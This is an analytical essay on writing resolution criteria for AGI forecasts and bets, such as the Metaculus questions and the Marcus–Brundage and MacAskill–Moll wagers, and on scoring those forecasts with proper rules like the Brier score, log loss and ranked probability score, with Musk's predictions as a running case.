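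Current models could almost certainly do the language and mathematics parts. The question has stayed open mainly because nobody has put one system through all four tests, and no company would make money by doing so. In late October 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median date of September 2027. Forecasters had put a quarter of their combined probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Unless some of those forecasts were out of date, forecasters thought there was about a one-in-four chance that the event had already happened and nobody had recorded it.

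Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports another remark by Mollick, that in March 2026 forecasters expected weak AGI to arrive later than they had expected before ChatGPT came out. The forecast date depends partly on when somebody will test a chatbot on an old video game, so a later date doesn't necessarily mean that AI has fallen behind expectations.

The delay also affects other questions. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer in October was 28. Suppose superintelligence arrives in January 2030. If a company passes the Atari test in September 2027, the gap is 28 months. If it waits until September 2028 to pass the test with the same technology, the gap is 16 months.

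### Too weak and too strong at once

Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question about "general" AI, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is harder. It was also open in October, with a median forecast of November 2030. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* preserves most of its criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges may send text, images and audio and do their best to identify it as a machine. With a suitable robot and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects and score 90% on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

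Critics who find this too weak point out that every item takes hours at most, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to run a project for a month. The wording also lets a developer train one network on just these four tasks, and that network might not be able to do anything else. Manifold, where users write their own questions and trade on them with play money, has a market titled *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* The price implied a 76% chance that it is, but only seven people had traded, and the market resolves on whether its author feels it would be "absurd" to call the passing system AGI.

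Others find the criteria too strict. A system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would fail them, even though it would change the economy more than one that builds model cars. The Turing test can also fail a model for reasons unrelated to intelligence. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, a commercial chatbot responds with a formal statement of its principles, which immediately shows the judge that it's a chatbot.

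Both sides are right, because the list leaves out long tasks and includes one that involves a robot. Making every item harder would answer the first group's objection but worsen the second group's problem. The list is also poorly suited to a forecast about "any individual human", because it only requires tasks that "at least some humans" can complete. A system could therefore pass without equalling the best person at any of them.

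Barnett later wrote a more exact Turing-test question. The judges and human participants must all be experts on AI and its weaknesses, and the AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five participants, that means at least one of them. The threshold is explicit, though some people may think it is too low.

### Tasks in the bets

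Wording matters in a bet because one side will lose money over it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake for charity. Under the rules, three judges spend two hours interviewing each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. The rules also exclude people with machine-enhanced intelligence. The criteria are precise, but passing the test is an unhelpful measure of whether a machine is smarter than any person, because a computer that knows far more than any person has to hide that knowledge to pass.

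Gary Marcus's first offer to Musk also had stated tasks. After Musk forecast AGI by 2029, Marcus proposed a $100,000 bet, and other people's contributions raised the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, list five tasks, of which AI would have to do three:

- explain what is happening in a film
- answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text
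- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk didn't reply. In April 2024, he forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered another bet, which an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised to $10 million. The open letter making the offer contains no test for settling the bet. If Musk had accepted, he and Marcus would have had to negotiate the meaning of "smarter" with $10 million at stake.

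Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, did take a bet with Marcus, on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, four from the 2022 list. Brundage wins if AI can do eight by the end of 2027.

| Task | What the judges would still have to decide |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including the jokes and the plot twist | how many films, and how many mistakes |
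| 2. Do the same for new novels | how often is "reliably" |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | whether they match the quality of the New York Times |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | which games are a fair sample |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | who has to be persuaded |
| 6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | how long to look for bugs |
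| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | literary merit |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | dramatic merit |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | which discoveries shift a paradigm |
| 10. Turn proofs into computer-checkable form | whether the AI managed 20 papers out of 20 |

Marcus and Brundage describe the first four tasks as ones for ordinary adults, the next two as expert work and the last four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. An AI that does all of the first six still needs two of the last four to meet the bet's terms, so the bet fits claims about the best humans fairly well, at least in writing and research. The AI systems may be partly tailored to each task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

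On 2 September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". He had earlier forecast that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Neither number is official, because Marcus is a party to the bet and the judges decide the score.

Marcus's count of zero looks too low. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from the month before his count, was far harder than the papers task 10 allows, which may quote only theorems already in formal libraries or close to them. The proof cost an estimated $300,000, within the bet's limit of about $1 million of computing per task. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games, which came out just after Marcus wrote, are evidence that AI can do task 4, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

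Task 9 is harder to judge. An AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but there's no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and the judges might want a discovery about nature. If they accept the solution along with task 10, Brundage wins as soon as AI does the first six tasks. If they reject the solution, he also needs a prize-worthy book or screenplay, or a different discovery.

The stakes are weaker evidence of what Marcus and Brundage believe than they appear to be, because both men have promised to donate their own amounts whoever wins, and the result decides only who chooses the charity. If the winner instead kept the loser's money, betting $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 would be worthwhile for Brundage only if he gave AI at least a 91% chance of succeeding (20,000/22,000).

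### Pass marks and the human standard

"Reliably" in tasks 2 and 6 and "almost any" in task 4 each need a number. Marcus and Brundage supplied one for task 10 after Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had framed it. They require the AI to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers. A Manifold question about the same ability sets the threshold at 75% of the proofs that appear on the main preprint server for mathematics in 2029.

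The two marks are much further apart than they look. A system that succeeds on exactly 75% of papers meets the Manifold standard but has a 0.3% chance of getting 20 out of 20 (0.75²⁰). With 95% reliability its chance is 36%, and with 99% it's 82%. Requiring a perfect score on a small sample can therefore fail a system that makes fewer mistakes than any mathematician.

Retakes have the opposite effect. If the 95% system may sit six exams, each with 20 new papers, it has a 93% chance of a perfect score on at least one. A drafter who sets a pass mark should therefore also set the number of sittings and say whether failures must be published. Otherwise, a company could test in private and announce only the success.

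The human standard also needs a precise definition. Another Manifold question, *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, compares AI with "an average human", which it defines in terms someone could test, as a majority of literate people aged 12 to 70 who have trained on the task for an hour with an expert. To adapt this for a claim about the best human, a drafter would replace the majority with named record-holders or the top finishers in a particular competition, and state how long they may practise and which tools they may use.

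### Built, tested or announced

The titles of both Metaculus AGI questions refer to a system that someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced". These three events can be many months apart. The proof of the Navier–Stokes problem came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so an ability can exist before outsiders can measure it.

For a bet on what AI can do, the best date to use is usually the date the system finished the test, provided the result becomes public within, say, six months of the deadline. If only the announcement date counts, a company can change the outcome by delaying a press release. If the date the system was built counts, the resolver has to rely on the company's private records.

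A question about an announcement is sometimes easier to settle. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and resolved the question as no. The same question about GPT-6 Astra would have been harder to settle. The AGI Society quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on whether AGI has arrived: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Even a clairvoyant would need to know whether the question counts a president's personal opinion as a claim by the company.

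### Who decides

A question that depends on an institution can become impossible to settle if the institution stops operating, as probably happened with the Loebner Prize. In September 2021 Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 14 March 2025 without giving a reason on the question's page. The most likely reason is that the prize was no longer being awarded, since the last contest took place in 2019, two years before the question opened. Without a contest, the lack of a medal wouldn't show whether any chatbot was good enough to win one.

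One more sentence in the criteria would have prevented this, for example one saying that the question resolves as "never" if three years pass without a contest. Asking about the ability instead of the medal also helps. The weak AGI question refers to a test "of the type" that would win silver, so it remained usable after the prize ended. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which attracted 791 forecasters, also asks about the test itself.

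Relying on unnamed experts is a worse way to resolve a forecast than relying on a defunct prize, because each side can find experts who agree with it. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* resolves as yes if "industry experts" agree. One trader refused to bet much because they considered such experts biased. Whether or not the experts are biased, the losing side will have a reason to reject the result.

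When OpenAI and Microsoft handed the decision on AGI to an expert panel in October 2025, they announced neither its members nor the definition it would use, so it was unclear what the panel would be deciding. But they included a good fallback for Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The rights would therefore end on a known date even if the panel never met or never agreed.

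Marcus and Brundage leave the choice of judges to mutual agreement. This is reasonable between two people who trust each other, but a party who expects to lose can object to every candidate. It's safer to name the judges and a ranked list of substitutes when the bet is signed, along with an outsider who appoints someone if the list runs out. The judges should also have a deadline. Marcus and Brundage allow theirs months to deliberate, so a bet about the end of 2027 may not have a result until well into 2028.

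### When nobody runs the test

Companies test the abilities they expect to sell or advertise. A forecast can therefore fail because nobody runs a test that is expensive, unfashionable or dull, as with Montezuma's Revenge. The same can happen with old benchmarks. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that at most one milestone on a list would be reached by the start of 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every subject in a standard set of exam questions, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Barnett noted that the outcome could depend on whether people were still publishing results on these benchmarks.

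Resolution criteria can treat a test that nobody has run in three ways. A strict rule counts it as a failure, which is clear but underestimates AI. A second option is to let judges decide whether AI could have passed. Marcus and Brundage do this, but limit the judges to what would have been feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The third is to resolve the question to a probability, as Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* does. If nobody has run the comparison, its author states how likely it is that an existing AI would have won after four months of one engineer's work. The author promised not to trade on the question, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

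The remaining option is to pay for the test. If the parties set money aside at the start, they can run the test on the last day before the deadline instead of guessing what a system could have done. This is the best rule for a large bet. For a small bet, the test may cost more than the stakes, so a limited judgement of feasibility is the sensible substitute.

### Ambiguity and later changes

Even careful forecasters find gaps in their own wording. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August she had decided that this forecast was clearly wrong, but when she went back to score it, she found the case "more ambiguous than I assumed" (Cotra 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*). Cotra was only grading herself, but when money is involved, traders look for such gaps on purpose. Alexander complains that prediction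 markets constantly try to cheat people "by gaming resolution criteria".

A bet from August 2026 shows how to close most of the gaps in advance. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that AI would cause explosive economic growth. The odds imply a 20% chance (60,000/300,000). MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms, several of which address specific ways the headline wording could go wrong.

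- **Recoveries.** Output must be 15% above the highest level reached in any quarter up to a year earlier. If it fell from 100 to 86 in a recession and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by 16% from the low point but by nothing from the peak.
- **Who counts as a person.** Only humans do. If statisticians added 100 million AI workers to a population of 340 million, measured output per head would drop by 23% overnight.
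- **Close calls.** The first official figure normally settles the bet. If it shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate of that quarter.
- **Revisions.** Once the bet has settled, later corrections to the data don't reopen it.
- **Inflation.** The parties adjust the payments for consumer prices, so a winner in 2033 isn't paid in cheaper dollars.

The parties agreed on these terms in public posts within two days, so drafting of this quality doesn't need lawyers. But the terms leave any dispute to a neutral arbiter, and the parties haven't chosen one. Payment also depends on the losers' honour, since nobody has set the money aside.

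The close-call rule is the most useful one to copy. Near any pass mark, measurement error decides the result, but the parties can specify in advance what extra evidence will settle a close score. For an AI exam, that could mean adding 40 tasks if the AI leads the best human by less than two points.

Resolution criteria also need a rule for amendments. After signing, Marcus and Brundage responded to Litt's concerns by softening task 10 to exclude proofs that depend on a lot of earlier work outside the formal libraries. They also added the New York Times as the standard for task 3. Both changes made the tasks clearer, and the parties agreed to them. A public question has hundreds of forecasters who can't all agree, so its author should allow only clarifications that leave existing forecasts meaningful, publish each with a date, and open a new question for anything larger. If no rule covers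 the situation, the question should end without a result and everyone should get their stakes back. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's March 2024 forecast "Mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult", which may be fair but can't settle a bet.

### Four forms of criterion

The cases above use four kinds of criterion, which have different strengths.

| Form | Cost | Clarity | Risk of gaming | Fit to "smarter than any individual human" |
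|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tests, all required | moderate; someone has to run every test | high if each test has a pass mark | developers can train for the listed tests | depends on the list, and one odd item can decide the result |
| Index threshold | almost nothing | high while the publisher keeps the index stable | developers train for the tests in the index | poor without human scores on the same scale |
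| Judging panel or open-ended examination | high | low until the judges rule | hard to train for, but the judges may be biased | best, if the examiners can choose any task people do |
| Economic effects | almost nothing | high | very low | poor, because effects come late and have other causes |

Requiring an AI to pass every test on a list is much more demanding than requiring it to pass any one of them. If an AI has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, its chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten tests, it's 35%. Real tests aren't independent, since a more capable system is more likely to pass each of them, so the true figure for five tests lies somewhere between 59% and 90%. Allowing a few failures makes the list much easier to pass. Under the eight-out-of-ten rule in the Marcus and Brundage bet, an AI with a 90% chance on each of ten independent tests has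 a 93% chance of success. This rule also keeps one neglected item, such as an Atari game, from blocking the result for years.

Metaculus has used an index this way, asking forecasters to predict the highest score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on 31 August 2026. Anyone can settle the question by looking up one number on that date. However, developers can also see the number and work to raise it. Epoch AI reports that some people's whole job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, and developers have the same incentive with any index that customers read. An index that combines many tests is harder to raise than a single benchmark score, but a forecaster should still specify the version of the index, because the publisher can change its contents between the forecast and the deadline.

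Open-ended exams are much harder to train for specifically. In the Turing-AGI Test, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed at the start of 2026, a judge designs several days of work that someone could do on a computer with internet access. For example, the AI might train as a call-centre operator and then take real calls, with feedback. It passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. Because the judge can invent any job, a developer can prepare only by making the system more generally competent. But Ng compares the AI with a skilled worker rather than the best one, and success at a single job is weak evidence of breadth. To test whether an AI is smarter than any individual human, the exam would need to cover many jobs and compare the AI with much stronger humans.

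Comparing an AI with top specialists is expensive. If 60 tasks each take a top specialist 20 hours, the specialists' work alone costs about $143,000 at *TasteVal*'s expert rate of $119 an hour, and the best people in many fields charge far more. A clear result also requires paying two or three judges to mark each piece of work without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. Hong and colleagues found that even their 11 office tasks took more work to run than most standard benchmarks.

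Economic criteria require no new data collection because governments already track output, and no AI company can fake a 15% rise in national output. But they don't measure whether an AI is smarter than any individual human. An AI could outscore every living person while regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of electricity kept growth at 3%. Growth could also exceed 15% because a billion copies of a competent system did ordinary work cheaply, even if no copy was smarter than a good accountant. MacAskill and Moll were betting on growth itself, so this didn't matter to them, but it makes their bet a poor way to settle Musk's forecast.

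A forecast about "any individual human" should therefore use the panel or open-ended examination if someone will pay for it, with tasks drawn at random so that neither the judges nor the developers choose them. A forecaster without that budget can use a list with a few permitted failures and accept a narrower claim. In either case, an index question and an economic question are worth asking separately. Including them in the main criteria would bring back the Atari game problem, since a system might beat every person on earth and still fail because of one quarter's output figures.

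## Scoring the forecasts

Once a resolver has answered a question, a scoring rule turns each forecaster's probability into a number. Forecasters who know the rule can adjust their answers to suit it, so it should give them no reason to state a probability they don't believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

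### Two proper rules

The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of yes and y is the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln p if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) if it is no. Lower scores are better for both.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of yes is q but states p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

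She can't change the second part, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Her expected log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so expected log loss is also lowest when p equals q.

Scoring forecasts by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected difference of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. She can lower it to 0.30 by saying 100%.

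The two proper rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Someone who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.61. At 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the log loss is infinite. Brier scores from different sources may also be on different scales. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) doubles the score used here, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

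### Translating "probably"

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI smarter than any one human would arrive "probably around the end of next year", as Morris reported. We can score this guess by assuming that the deadline was 31 December 2025 and that no such AI had arrived by then.

| Meaning of "probably" | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |

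Musk gave no number, so these scores depend on the probability a reader assigns to his words as well as on his forecast. *Perception of Probability Words* describes a 2019 survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, whose median reading of "probably" was 70%. The middle half of the answers ran from 60% to 75%, which would give Musk a Brier score between 0.36 and 0.56. In 1964 Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed a standard meaning of about 75% for "probable", but the 23 NATO officers in a later study didn't follow his scale even though they knew it.

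Other words are much vaguer. "Maybe" can mean anything from 22% to 89%, according to research cited in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that the more than 5,000 people who took Kucharski's quiz split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more likely. People's opinions about a claim can also affect how they interpret the probability word attached to it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that this effect is larger in language models than in people, which is a reason not to have a chatbot convert the words into numbers.

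Musk wrote in 2024 that when he predicts dates, he generally aims for the 50th percentile, so that half his predictions come late and half early. "Probably" would then mean a 50% chance by the date he gave, and his miss would score 0.25, the same as a coin toss.

But anyone who aims for 50% should be right about half the time. In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and M. found 43 of Musk's predictions whose deadlines had passed, and only seven, or 16%, had come true on time. If each had an independent 50% chance, seven or fewer would come true only about once in 220,000 tries. The predictions aren't independent, since 17 of them concern Tesla or cars, and Greenberg and M. acknowledge that his failures may be easier to find than his successes. Still, the search would have to have missed many more successes than failures for his true record to be 50%. With hindsight,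 someone who gave every one of these predictions a 16% chance would have had an average Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for someone who took Musk at his word and gave each one 50%.

A 16% success rate isn't necessarily bad, because some of the predictions were about very difficult things. But a date from Musk should carry little weight as an estimate of the date by which something is 50% likely to happen. Only one of the 43 predictions was about AI, so the record is better evidence of his optimism about deadlines than of his understanding of the technology.

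### Scoring a range of dates

Forecasts that give probabilities for several deadlines need a different scoring rule. Suppose forecasters A and B published these probabilities that the event would happen by the end of each year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| B | 5% | 15% | 30% | 45% |

The ranked probability score (RPS) is the Brier score for each deadline, added up:

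RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

Fₖ is the stated chance that the event happens by deadline k. Oₖ is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) uses this form. Some versions divide by the number of deadlines, which doesn't affect the ranking.

If the event happens during 2028, O is 0 for the first three deadlines and 1 for the last. A scores 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.39, and B scores 0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.09 + 0.3025, or about 0.42. The next table gives the results for every possible year, with the log loss for comparison.

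| Event happens in | RPS, A | RPS, B | Log loss, A | Log loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.39 | 2.42 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| 2026 | 0.39 | 1.52 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| 2027 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 2.30 | 1.90 |
| 2028 | 1.39 | 0.42 | 2.30 | 1.90 |
| a later year, or never | 2.19 | 0.32 | 2.30 | 0.60 |

Log loss depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the period in which the event happened. A gave 10% each to 2027, to 2028 and to everything later, so A's log loss is the same for all three. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that the RPS also takes into account how far the rest of the probability was from that period. A's RPS therefore gets steadily worse the later the event happens after the early dates A favoured.

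If the event happens in 2027, A wins narrowly on the RPS and B wins on log loss. Both rules are strictly proper, so neither result is a mistake, but the forecasters should agree on a rule before they know the outcome. The RPS is usually the better choice for AI dates because a forecast that is off by one year is more useful than one that is off by ten. However, the RPS depends on the choice of deadlines. With monthly deadlines in 2025 and year-end deadlines after that, 2025 would have dominated the total.

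### Scoring before the event has happened

If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, only the first two terms of the RPS can be scored, because the outcomes for 2027 and 2028 are still unknown. A's partial score is 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74, and B's is 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025.

Gneiting and Raftery point out that a sum of proper scores is itself proper, so neither forecaster could have expected to improve this total by reporting a probability they didn't believe for 2025 or 2026. The comparison is fair only if both forecasters answered for the same deadlines, because someone who joined in 2026 would have no 2025 term in their total.

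The partial scores make the evidence against A look stronger than it is. A's score is about 30 times B's, but A gave a 30% chance that the event wouldn't happen by the end of 2026 and B gave 85%. The result was therefore only 2.8 times as likely under B's view as under A's. A reader who had trusted both equally should now give B's view a probability of 74% (0.85/(0.85 + 0.30)).

Partial scores also don't show who will be ahead at the end. If the event comes in 2027, A will overtake B. A third forecaster who gave 5%, 15%, 95% and 99% would have the same partial score as B, even though this forecaster is almost sure the event will come in 2027 and B thinks it will probably come after 2028 or never.

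Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) adapts the standard scores to such data. In the simplest case, the adapted log loss is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to all later dates. At the end of 2026, this is 1.20 for A and 0.16 for B. Scoring in the middle of a year is harder because A and B didn't say how much of that year's probability belonged to the remaining months.

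The proofs also assume that the time when observation stops is independent of when the event happens. This assumption would fail if a forecasting site closed a question because AI seemed close to passing, or if a pundit published the scores in whichever month they looked best. Fixing the review dates in advance prevents both problems.

### When the date keeps moving

In 2025 Musk forecast that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure". *2025 in AI predictions* lists the statement among forecasts for 2026. The forecasts he made in 2026 had deadlines in 2027 and 2028.

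A prediction reissued with a new date is a separate forecast that needs its own entry, wording and deadline, and the old forecast still counts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance every January that the event will happen by the end of that year, and it happens in the fifth year. The four misses and one success give an average Brier score of (4 × 0.49 + 0.09)/5 = 0.41. Someone who gave 20% every year would average (4 × 0.04 + 0.64)/5 = 0.16. The first forecaster can truthfully say in the fifth year that the prediction came true, but the average still includes the four years in which it didn't. But the misses aren't independent evidence of poor judgement, because one mistaken belief about the technology could have caused them all.

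Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, so a scoring system mustn't penalize revision itself. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe one solution, which is to score the forecast in force on each day and average the results. If someone gives 70% for the first 300 days of a year and 5% for the last 65, and the event doesn't happen, the average Brier score is 0.40. Counting only the final forecast would give 0.0025. Daily scoring gives some credit for the revision but still counts the 300 days before it.

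MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026), a satirical site, gives half credit to predictions that come true late or only partly. It scores Musk's 73 settled predictions at 24% accuracy, though only eight (11%) fully came true on time. Half credit for lateness rewards naming an early date for anything that will happen eventually, since the forecaster will get at least half. The ranked probability score (RPS) gives credit for near misses without this problem, if the forecaster states probabilities.

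### The event and the answer

A score measures how well a forecaster predicted the answer to the question, which may differ from whether the event happened. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will be smarter than any individual human by some deadline. If it is, the written criteria have a 70% chance of giving a yes. They might give a no because nobody runs one of the tests. If AI isn't smarter, the criteria still have a 10% chance of giving a yes, perhaps because a system saw the test questions in training.

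| | Question resolves yes | Question resolves no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Event didn't happen | 7% | 63% | 70% |
| Total | 28% | 72% | 100% |

The answer has a 28% chance of being yes. The event has happened in only 75% of the cases where the answer is yes (21/28) and in 12.5% of the cases where the answer is no (9/72).

A proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster for stating 28% rather than 30%. These numbers are too close for anyone to tell from her forecast which question she answered. But if she thinks the event has a 90% chance, the chance that the question resolves yes is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64%. If she enters 90% because she is thinking of the headline, her expected Brier score rises by 0.26², or about 0.07.

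There is some evidence that forecasters read the criteria. The AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's analysis of the answers found that many respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because such scores might bring more scrutiny. That is a reason to lower a forecast of the reported score, but not a forecast of ability. The respondents were wrong about the companies' reluctance, and their median forecast of 62% was well below the final score of 82%.

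Readers often treat a forecast of how a question will resolve as a forecast of the event itself, even when forecasters don't. The Metaculus date for "general AI" has been quoted as a date for AI that beats people at every task, which the question's criteria don't require. The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters for two numbers, the chance of the event as they understand it and the chance that the question resolves yes. Only the second can be scored, but a large gap between the two would show that the forecaster distrusts the criteria.

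### Verdicts on Musk's 2025 date

Several websites have graded Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. None counts it as a success, though their reasons differ.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Musk's forecast among four misses in five settled forecasts. Another miss shows how much a verdict can depend on the grading rule. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The rule counts this as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and the site cites a 17.3% rise in their number. Hinton may well have been wrong about performance too, but the number of radiologists can't show whether software read scans better than they did. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, checked the verdict and agreed, but this doesn't resolve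 the problem because both applied the same rule. Grok also comes from Musk's AI company, which would make it a questionable check on Musk's own forecast.

Boys Who Cried AI judged the forecast by performance across all cognitive tasks but cites no test. The site's list of entries, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), has only two statuses, "Closed (falsified)" and "Open". It can't record that a forecast came true, so its verdicts can't show how often forecasters are right.

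Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* argues that no serious observer, Musk included, claims that AI smarter than any human arrived in 2025. This is an appeal to opinion, but the part about Musk is better evidence than it looks. He was still forecasting such AI at Davos in January 2026, which makes little sense if he thought it had already arrived. Marcus bases his verdict on what machines can't do, such as reliably avoid making up facts or write Pulitzer-worthy novels.

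Whether a sceptic should accept these grounds depends on how one reads "smarter than any individual human". On the strict best-specialist reading, the forecast clearly missed, because a single task that a person does better is enough to make it false. Months after the deadline, nine of the ten professional forecasters on Metaculus still finished above every bot. Marcus's examples also support this conclusion.

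On the composite reading, a sceptic could reply that a list of weaknesses doesn't establish the AI's total, and none of these sites compared totals. Musk's statement at Davos is the best evidence against the composite claim, but it is indirect. The fair verdict is a miss on the strict best-specialist reading and a probable miss on the composite reading, which no measurement has settled. A tracker may still count an undemonstrated claim as false, which is a sensible default when a forecaster has announced a date, but it should publish that rule beside the verdict.

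### Ambiguous results

A resolver who can't decide between yes and no has three options. The first is to state a probability, r, that the event happened, and use it to weight the two possible scores, so that a forecast of p scores r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p². If a resolver thought there was a 20% chance that Musk's forecast had come true on the composite reading, a forecast of 70% would score 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.41, instead of the 0.49 it would score if the question resolved no. Forecasters can still expect to do best by stating their real beliefs, as long as the resolver states r honestly.

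The second option is to give partial credit. State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count as zero and 57% if they count as half, so it helps that the report publishes both rates.

The third is to cancel the question. The AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but OpenAI then removed the category from its framework, so the question ended without a result. Cancelling is fair when the cause is unrelated to the answer, but it distorts forecasters' incentives when one answer leads to more disputes than the other. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. If it happens, disputes lead the resolver to cancel the question half the time, and if it doesn't, the question always resolves to no. Among questions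 that count, the chance of a yes is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% would then do best by stating about 18%.

### Shorter questions as a check on skill

Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can judge forecasters by their accuracy on AGI, because AGI is a one-time event that hasn't happened. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' predictions and from past predictions that had failed.

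Some forecasts with early dates have resolved, however. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Until the event happens, every deadline that passes counts against whoever expected it sooner, so a good score so far may reflect only late dates. Someone who had given a 0% chance every year since 1965 would have a perfect record on either rule, but would get an infinite log loss in the year the event happened.

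Shorter-term questions produce results for both sides, but a fair test needs many of them. If independent events each have a 70% chance, a forecaster who always says 90% will be ahead of one who always says 70% after one question 70% of the time. After 20 questions, the overconfident forecaster is still ahead 11% of the time. The expected gap between their average scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 questions. The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, used more than 100 questions in each season of about nine months, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein. They recommend picking the top 2% from thousands of participants. By comparison, Cotra made ten forecasts for 2026, five at about 80% and five at about 20%. These are much easier to score than Musk's, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer of the five 80% forecasts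 right about a quarter of the time.

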